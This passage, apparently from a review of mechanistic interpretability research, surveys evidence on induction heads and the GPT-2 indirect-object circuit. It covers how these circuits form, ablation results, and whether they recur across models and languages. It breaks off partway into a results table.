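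"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tries to explain in-context learning, measured as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more text. The score is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this score rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The final score was about the same in models of very different sizes.

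Induction heads appeared in the same window, which for the large models was the first 1% to 2% of training. The training loss also had a visible bump there. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at completing " The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at the first " Mrs Potter", which comes after two occurrences of " Mrs Dursley". Induction would produce both changes. One-layer models showed none of this.

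Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, and offered six lines of evidence. One is that induction heads form at the same point in training as in-context learning sharply improves, but this is only a correlation. Apart from some small models that used another dataset, all the models were also trained on the same tokens in the same order, which partly explains why the timing is similar across models.

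For stronger evidence they changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key one place earlier:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training adjusts the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$, a number between 0 and 1. The mixing does the previous-token head's work, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The result supports the mechanism directly, because the change supplied only the part that the theory says a one-layer model lacks.

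Ablation provided the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, which measures the gap in loss between early and late tokens, because a model with fewer other ways of predicting a token benefits more from repetition in the context.

The three other lines of evidence concern whether the result extends to large models. Some heads that pass the random-token test also do more abstract work. In a 40-layer model, one head translates between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in another language's version of the sentence. Another continues an invented pattern. It matches "January bird" mainly with "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than with "grey bird", and puts about 65% of its attention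 on correct examples. Olsson and colleagues also argued that the copying mechanism could naturally support inexact matches, and that large models are similar enough to small ones to justify extrapolating from them.

They rated the evidence as a whole as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
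| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of its full-scale models. Its evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is also stronger for the point in training when in-context learning abruptly improves than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change in between even if the in-context learning score stays constant.

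### What has to form first

Singh and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained small transformers on synthetic data and held chosen activations fixed throughout training, so that the rest of the network learned as if part of the circuit already worked. They identified three subcircuits that must be in place. One carries the previous token forward, one matches it against the current token, and one copies the result. The interaction between these subcircuits caused the abrupt change, and its timing depended on the training data.

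Gradual learning can produce a jump, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each of the three subcircuits has a strength between 0 and 1, and the benefit to the model is the product of the three strengths. When all three are at 0.1, the benefit is 0.001, and doubling one of them adds only another 0.001. When two are already at 1, raising the third from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1, a hundred times as much. Training therefore strengthens each part slowly until the others are partly in place, after which they all improve quickly.

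Previous-token heads appear at about the time expected if induction heads depend on them. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) found that strong attention to the previous token emerges in small Pythia models after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. This is just before the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, although the two studies used different models and data.

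Not every previous-token head specialises before the induction heads. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu tracked how varied each head's output was across a set of prompts, as a sign of specialisation. All five induction heads passed the threshold between steps 800 and 1,000, while the nine previous-token heads passed it between steps 800 and 4,600. Some previous-token heads must therefore have specialised after induction was under way, perhaps for other purposes.

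### Few-shot learning and function vectors

"In-context learning" also commonly means the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small". An induction head has little to copy here, because neither "big" nor "small" appears earlier in the prompt.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2024) identified heads that seem better suited to this kind of task. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that demonstrate a task and inserted the result into a prompt without useful examples. The model then often performed the task. The inserted vector is called a function vector, and the heads that contribute most to it are called function-vector heads.

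In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads score highly on both measures, which can make induction heads look more important than they are. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy much less when they kept the ones with high function-vector scores.

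This result is compatible with the earlier ablations, which measured loss on ordinary text in small models. Names and phrases often recur in such text, and copying them lowers the loss even if it doesn't help with few-shot tasks. But the result is evidence against the broader proposal that induction heads cause most in-context learning in large models, at least where that means learning a task from examples.

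Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads earlier in training, before becoming function-vector heads. They suggest that induction may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, a comparison of two models can depend on how long each has trained, because heads that develop in the same way may be at different stages.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

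The translation head described above had a high prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. A head that mainly copied literal text scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Both meet the definition of an induction head, but they copy different things.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of copying. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept-level induction heads attend to the ends of words that span several tokens and copy the word's meaning as a unit. A model can use both at once to repeat ordinary text, but copying nonsense tokens requires the token-level heads, and translating single words relies on the concept-level ones.

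When Feucht and colleagues removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. They also patched the outputs of concept-level heads between prompts and found that these outputs represent words independently of language.

Both routes find a relevant earlier position and carry its content forward, so described this way they share an algorithm. They differ in what counts as a match and in what the head copies. A random-token test can easily miss a concept-level head, because random tokens do not form meaningful words. Counts of induction heads based on that test therefore mostly cover token-level heads.

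### Different seeds and sizes

Trott examined nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For every head, he measured the average share of attention on the previous token in English stories. He then followed the strongest head in each model over training.

The timing was consistent, with the rise coming between about steps 512 and 2,000 in all four model sizes. In larger models the rise was slightly earlier and steeper, and reached a higher peak. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. High correlations are expected here, since any two curves that rise once at about the same time and stay high will correlate strongly.

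The layer in which previous-token heads formed was much less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but their exact position was inconsistent. Trott measured only where heads attend and did not ablate them, so the study shows that the attention pattern recurs but doesn't establish that the heads have the same function in every model.

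Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split while studying ambiguous words. They looked for heads that attend from a word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb" or "friendly lamb". The head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia-14M seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In both cases, attention increased most sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

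This evidence is only partly independent. The models are the same nine that Trott used, and the clarifying word in the test sentences always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would score well. In the main version of the model, Rivière and Trott showed that one of their two candidates was largely such a head. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", while the other candidate still attended to "friendly". Ablating the two candidates in that version impaired the model's ability to distinguish meanings, but Rivière and Trott did not repeat the ablation across seeds.

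Evidence about the complete induction circuit across random seeds comes from a much smaller model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters, which has two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. The researchers measured each head's "susceptibility" to a token, which reflects whether small changes to the head's weights that improve the model overall also make that token more likely. Repeated sequences produced a distinctive pattern of susceptibilities across the heads. Earlier work had used such patterns to identify the heads of the induction circuit in four training runs, and Wang and colleagues found that the overall structure developed in much the same way in all four. The circuit has only one possible arrangement in a two-layer model, so these models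 cannot be used to test whether its position varies.

### Newer models

Xu repeated the ablations in 2026 on three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers from different families. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters, but only some of its MLPs are active for a given token. The table gives the share of synthetic repeated sequences that each model completed correctly.

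| Model | Induction heads | Strongest previous-token head | No ablation | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.4, 7.0, 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| OLMo 1B | 2.11, 4.12, 12.8 | 11.10 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| OLMoE | 5.10, 7.0, 9.8, 12.14 | 8.10 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% |

Removing either group almost eliminated induction in all three, as the two-head mechanism predicts, but the starting accuracy was low and the controls are weak. Xu lists identical random-head results for both ablations, even though the previous-token groups are two to three times as large and include heads in other layers. The effect of random ablation also varied widely. In a related test on Pythia 1B with a larger group of heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3% across eight random choices.

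The result is clearer in the 124-million-parameter model because it started at 16.1%. Removing three induction heads and three previous-token heads together reduced this to 0.85%, while removing random heads reduced it to 10.6%. Removing a single induction head lowered it by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing a single previous-token head lowered it by at most 1. The previous-token heads may compensate for one another, or the induction heads may depend more on other previous-token heads than on these three.

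A head can only receive information from heads in earlier layers. In OLMo 1B, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, so it cannot feed the induction heads in layers 2 and 4. Yet removing just those two induction heads reduced accuracy to 0.05%. The necessary information must come from weaker previous-token heads in the first two layers, so a head's score on the attention test is a poor guide to its place in the circuit. Finding the actual connections would require path patching, which Xu did not do.

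The number of induction heads also differs between models. With the same threshold, Xu counted three in Pythia 1B but eleven in the smaller Pythia 410M. In the 124-million-parameter model, the set of induction heads stayed the same when training continued on a second collection of web text. Once formed, the circuit can evidently be stable within a model, though in another model it may consist of different heads in different layers.

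The induction motif recurs most clearly in the role its heads play. Heads that match and copy have turned up in every transformer with at least two layers in these studies, across seeds, sizes and families. The algorithm also recurs when tokens repeat literally, and it extends beyond transformers, since attention-free models such as Mamba can also learn to continue repeated sequences. The evidence for the wiring is strongest in small attention-only models, where researchers have read the K-composition from the weights. In billion-parameter models, they have shown only that induction fails without previous-token heads as a group.

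## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The induction circuit also occurs within larger circuits. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses one of these to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the most likely wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this circuit and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. Four of the 26 are induction heads, although they do not supply the next word here.

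### One sentence through the circuit

The procedure that Wang and colleagues propose has three steps. The circuit finds all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discards any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that is left. The heads divide the work as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads arrive at the same information by attending to "went", the token after the first "John".
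2. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the information stored there. It enters the queries of the name-mover heads and lowers their attention to "John".
3. The name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, that is mostly "Mary".

The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads feed the keys of the induction heads, the duplicate-token and induction heads feed the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads feed the queries of the name movers. The two remaining classes are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which mostly matter when the regular name movers are missing.

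| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
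| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues found these heads with path patching, working backwards from the output. For each prompt they made a second version with three unrelated names and no repeats, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". They then patched the direct path from each of the model's 144 heads to the output, using the head's activity on the second version. A direct path could pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

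Replacing the direct output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues found that these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. To test whether the heads copy names in general, they multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. The name appeared there more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

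In the second round, Wang and colleagues looked for what makes the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". They focused on the name movers' queries because the values and keys were unlikely sources. The OV matrices simply copy, and the keys at "Mary" are computed before the repeated name appears. Using path patching from every head to the queries, they identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John".

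These four heads attend to the second "John" but affect attention to the first, so they must receive the first one's location from somewhere else. A third round of patching, into the four heads' values, identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching into the four heads' keys added three more heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). The last round patched into the induction heads' keys at the token "went" and identified the two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect, so these heads appear to rely on K-composition and not on Q-composition.

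### A pointer and a name

S-inhibition heads could suppress "John" by passing on either the name or the position of its first occurrence. The name would make the name movers avoid attending to that token wherever it occurs, while the position would make them avoid attending to that place whichever token is there. Wang and colleagues distinguished between the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences.

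One alteration swaps the first two names. The repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence now stands where "Mary" stands in the original. With these outputs patched in, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model preferred "John". Another alteration replaces the names with unrelated ones in the same positions, and the logit difference fell only to 2.45. Across all the combinations they tried, the result was close to

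$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,p+0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it points to "Mary", and $t$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for "Mary". For the swapped sentence the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, somewhat below the measured value. Both signals matter, but the position matters more. It is probably a distance between the two occurrences of "John" and not an absolute position, because outputs from sentences with extra text at the start worked just as well.

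The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position. Altering the position in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop seen when the S-inhibition heads themselves were altered, while altering the name caused less than 8%. The name must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, perhaps directly from the second "John", which they attend to.

An induction head can therefore keep its attention pattern while later heads use its output differently. On ordinary repeated text, attending to "went" would help the model predict "went", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the same output as a pointer to "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes that pointer, and they did not check the weights of the induction or duplicate-token heads.

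### How much the circuit recovers

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference between the indirect object and the subject was 3.56, which corresponds to the indirect object being about 35 times as probable. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of cases.

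"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit by replacing the activations outside it with their averages over prompts with three different names. Averages over the original prompts would have preserved the information that a name repeats. The circuit's mean logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, so it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Removing heads one class or one subset at a time showed that each of the 26 heads contributes at least 1% of the original logit difference.

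A high recovery rate was easy to achieve. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. The larger circuit is still the better account, because it usually stayed closer to the model when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both. But it failed the harshest version of that test, in which a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets included heads from several classes, and nobody has explained what the sets have in common.

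The 87% figure also leaves out the MLPs, which stayed intact throughout. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads thus describe how information moves between positions but leave the processing at each position unexplained. The score also depends on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues had warned. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the faithfulness of the same 26 heads at 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resampling.

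### The same parts in a second task

The circuit breaks down into three smaller functional motifs, which detect a duplicate, suppress it, and copy what remains. The detecting heads also work outside this task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Testing whether the model also suppresses and copies things other than names requires a different task.

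In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied a task called Colored Objects. After a solved example, each prompt lists three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 medium. They first confirmed by path patching that it has an indirect-object circuit with the same main parts as GPT-2 small's.

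On Colored Objects, duplicate-token and induction heads again detect a repetition, this time of the word "pencil" in the question. Mover heads again copy the answer, and the most important ones are mostly the heads that copy names. The middle step differs because three "content gatherer" heads attend from the last token to the question and pass on which object it concerns, so the mover heads receive information about what to copy instead of what to avoid. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads had no effect.

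The indirect-object and Colored Objects circuits share 25 of the 32 heads found in either, an overlap of 78%. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover appear only in the indirect-object circuit, and the three content gatherers appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. Two other tasks overlap much less with the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium. The model's indirect-object circuit includes only 3 of the 18 components it uses to complete a range of years, and 4 of the 16 it uses to name a country's capital, all four of them mover heads. The 78% overlap is not typical, because Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects after noticing that it seemed to call for a strategy similar to the one for the indirect-object task.

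The model always answered with one of the three listed colours but often picked the wrong one, so its accuracy was 49.6%. Suppressing the wrong colours would prevent this kind of mistake, but the inhibition heads, though active, spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, half to each. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

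The intervention tested how the heads are connected. It was not a way to improve the model, since the researchers had to know the answer to choose where the heads should attend. Intervening on the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and they work mainly through other heads. After the full intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names, even though the model does not use it well on this task without intervention. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about the question arrives too late, since the content gatherers are in nearly the same layers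 as the inhibition heads.

Larger models may reuse particular heads less across tasks. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the output were the same for both tasks. In GPT-2 XL, none were, though several heads still acted as movers on both.

### Shared parts in string editing

The name and colour tasks are related only through the researchers' interpretation, whereas Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks that are related by definition. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating, reversing, or swapping the first and last symbols. Unlike GPT-2, which has only a decoder, the model has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. For each operation, they learned a mask over the individual numbers that the attention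 and MLP layers output, keeping as few as possible and replacing the rest with their averages.

The copy circuit was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. The repeat circuit copied with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not perform the repeat operation. We would expect this if the operations shared a copying component and each added something to it.

The overlaps are harder to interpret. Most pairs of circuits shared 20% to 30% of the activations found in either circuit. The largest circuit kept 39% of the model's activations, and two random selections of that size would share about 24%. The reverse, swap and shift (moving the first symbol to the end) circuits had clearly larger overlaps, at 36% to 42%. Yet these three did worse at one another's tasks than circuits with less in common, so a large overlap did not mean that one circuit could replace another.

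Mondorf and colleagues also merged circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either circuit. The repeat and reverse circuits both fail at "echo", which copies a string and adds its last symbol once more, but the merged circuit performed it with 78% accuracy. Merging the swap and reverse circuits gave only 33% accuracy on shift and lowered accuracy on reversing from 96% to 45%. Circuits can evidently combine to do something new, but they also interfere with one another. These results come from one small model trained on one artificial dataset, and the circuits changed noticeably when Mondorf and colleagues replaced the activations outside them with zeros instead of averages.

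### When both names repeat

Inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to" is an easy test of the three-step procedure, because both names then occur twice. If the model discards every repeated name, it will have none left to output and should have no basis for preferring "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested prompts that repeat the indirect object, "Mary". The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model wrongly chose the subject 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the subject did not hurt performance, so the longer text did not cause the drop. Repeating "Mary" matters, as the procedure implies, but the model still usually answers correctly.

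Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the circuit and the model on such prompts, including some in which "Mary" occurs three times. They measured the following mean logit differences.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
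| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit outperforms the full model on prompts that repeat "Mary" as well as "John", which should make it fail. When "Mary" occurs three times, it does so by more than a factor of two. Nainani and colleagues traced this result to how the circuit was tested. The circuit includes its duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", so their output at the second "Mary" is replaced with an average. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal that "John" repeats but none that "Mary" does. Fixing the positions in advance had in effect marked which name to suppress. This makes no difference on the original prompts, because only one name repeats.

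In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to "John", which helps explain why the model is still right more than half the time. It is unclear why these two heads favor "John". In all of these prompts "John" is the last name before the blank, so a preference for the most recent repeated name would produce the same result. The model also does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

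Nainani and colleagues then looked for a circuit that handles the new prompts as the model does. They kept all 26 heads and 110 edges of the old circuit and, for each extra "Mary", added ten edges from that token to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Starting from the old circuit guaranteed a large overlap, so the shared edges, 92% and 85%, are weak evidence that the model reuses it. Repeating the path patching over every head in the model gave better evidence, because it again identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. The added edges also greatly improved the match with the model for three occurrences of "Mary", but only slightly for two, where the circuit's performance went from 29% above the model's to 23% below it.

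The objection therefore counts more against the description of the circuit than against the circuit itself. When the prompt changes, the heads keep their roles and the circuit needs only a few more edges. The stated algorithm fails because it treats suppression as all or nothing. A better description is that the circuit suppresses each repeated name to some degree, and the model favours the name that is suppressed less. As this predicts, the model's logit difference falls with every extra "Mary". The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still gives the original description, in which the circuit finds the names, removes the repeated ones and outputs the rest.

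One description may not cover every case, even on the original prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each important head, they identified which earlier components wrote the information that determined where it attended. In GPT-2 small, the circuits clustered by the order of the two names, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. Averaging over both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, would merge these mechanisms into one.

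The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes on ordinary prompts. With mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues found that it agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct answer on the rest of the prompts that the model got wrong. Mistakes are so rare on this task that they barely affect an average score. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would restore the mistakes, adding heads only at particular token positions. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a fresh set of 26,000 prompts, up from 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. In the cases they traced, the additions changed the queries or keys of the name movers already in the circuit,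 which influenced which name those heads copied.

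## The indirect-object task in other transformers

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, and Merullo and colleagues found the same main parts in GPT-2 medium. The two models share a design and a training set, so the circuit could depend on either. Other researchers have looked for it in models with different designs, training data and languages. Some conclude that the circuit recurs almost unchanged, while others conclude that each model solves the task in its own way.

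### Pythia through training and across sizes

The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, and their developers saved 154 checkpoints of each. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses these checkpoints to follow the circuits for four tasks over 300 billion training tokens, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of the four was the indirect-object task, which every model except the smallest learned.

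Path patching in the fully trained Pythia-160M revealed a circuit with the same main steps as GPT-2 small's. Induction heads feed S-inhibition heads, which feed name movers. Larger Pythia models also have duplicate-token heads, which Pythia-160M lacks. Pythia's circuits also include copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that appeared earlier if the model is already inclined to predict it. Unlike GPT-2 small's negative name movers, these heads help the model answer correctly, because they mainly lower the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

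To check whether this procedure stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues computed three scores at each checkpoint:

1. the share of all heads' direct effect on the logit difference that comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads;
2. the share of all heads' effect on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads;
3. the share of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

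For example, if the effects of all heads on the name movers added up to 2.0 and S-inhibition heads contributed 1.2 of that, the second score would be 60%. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the first score stayed above 70% and the other two were generally above 50%. None of the scores changed sharply once the circuit had formed.

The individual heads did change. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. The larger models' circuits kept more of their components between checkpoints, but they also had more components, mostly because more heads shared each role. Comparing two checkpoints by head number could therefore make it seem that the circuit had changed when only the heads filling its roles had.

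The evidence is strongest for the last step of the circuit. A score of 50% means that heads with no known role account for the other half of the effect. The third score also depends on a lenient test, in which a head counts as an induction or duplicate-token head if it scores above average for that behaviour. The researchers did also inspect attention patterns by hand. Because all the models share a design and training data, these results cannot show whether the circuit would also appear in models with a different design or different training data.

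### Models of English and Chinese

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models that have the same numbers of layers and heads but were trained on different languages. GPT-2 small was trained on English text and a distilled version of CPM on Chinese. The researchers translated the indirect-object prompts into Chinese and had native speakers check the translations. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on 99.5% of the English prompts, and CPM did so on 84.5% of the Chinese ones.

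Path patching identified previous-token, duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads in both CPM and GPT-2 small. As the mechanism predicts, when Zhang and colleagues ablated CPM's S-inhibition head 7.0, the name movers promoted both names instead of favouring the indirect object. The heads are also at similar depths. CPM's clearest name movers are in layers 8 and 9, GPT-2 small's are in layers 9 and 10, and both models have S-inhibition heads in layer 7.

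The two models share the main roles and the algorithm, but their suppressing heads are connected differently. CPM has no negative name movers, but it has a copy-suppression head, 11.2, which reads directly from the duplicate-token heads rather than from the S-inhibition heads. Because there is only one model per language, the difference could come from the language, the rest of the training data or the random seed.

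Zhang and colleagues compared English and Chinese head by head in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They recorded how often each head made a large contribution to the residual stream on 50 prompts in each language, and the two sets of frequencies had a correlation of 0.72. Because some heads are active on almost any text, the researchers also compared the English prompts with an unrelated English task, forming the past tense, and got a correlation of 0.48. The overlap between languages is thus larger than general activity would explain. Using path patching, they also found that most of the heads had the same roles in both languages.

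In the past-tense task, English changes the verb ("walk" becomes "walked"), but Chinese does not. In Qwen2-0.5B, heads that copy the verb were active in both languages, while a head that promotes past-tense forms was often active only in English. Removing the last few MLPs reduced the share of English prompts on which the right verb ranked first from 58% to 18%, but the share in Chinese stayed at about 25%. The model seems to use a common copying mechanism and add a component for English inflection.

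Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found similar sharing on subject-verb agreement, where a model must choose "has" after a singular subject and "have" after a plural one. In Gemma 2B, head 13.7 has the largest effect in both English and Spanish. It writes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction of the residual stream. A neuron in the same layer's MLP reads that direction and promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

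Ferrando and Costa-jussà located the direction using only English sentences, then added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction from the head's output on sentences with plural subjects switched the model to singular verbs. This is stronger evidence of a shared circuit than an overlap between lists of heads, because it shows that the same direction controls verb number in both languages.

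The study found heads with the same role in Gemma 7B (22.6) and Gemma 2 2B (19.3). In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the model's preference for the correct Spanish verb but reversed it only for plural subjects. All three models come from one developer's series, and English and Spanish mark agreement in similar ways, so the result may not extend to other model families or less similar languages.

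### An early test at 70 billion parameters

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested whether the methods that had worked on GPT-2 small would also work on a model hundreds of times larger, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, in particular how it gets from the correct answer to that answer's letter.

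The methods for locating components also worked on this model. Of its 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. As in GPT-2 medium's Colored Objects circuit, "content gatherer" heads move information to the last token about what to copy. "Correct letter" heads then use this information in their queries to attend to the matching letter and copy it.

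Lieberum and colleagues had less success working out what information passes between the heads. They suspected that the correct-letter heads look for "the Nth item in a list", but part of what the heads use must be specific to the usual letters. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads built on the original labels recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

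The study does not show whether circuits recur across model sizes. Chinchilla models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter only 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing, so they had no working circuit to compare with the large model's.

### Three models that depend on different heads

The main evidence against recurrence comes from *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), which covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the same three models as Xu's induction tests. OLMoE is similar to OLMo in design and data, but each of its layers contains 64 expert networks, eight of which process any given token.

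Xu selected heads by attention pattern. From the last token, candidate name movers attend more to the indirect object than to the subject, and candidate S-inhibition heads attend more to the subject. The other two groups are previous-token heads and induction heads. Xu mean-ablated each group and measured how often the correct name was the model's top prediction. The table gives the change in percentage points. Brackets show the average change from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers, where Xu reports it.

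| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
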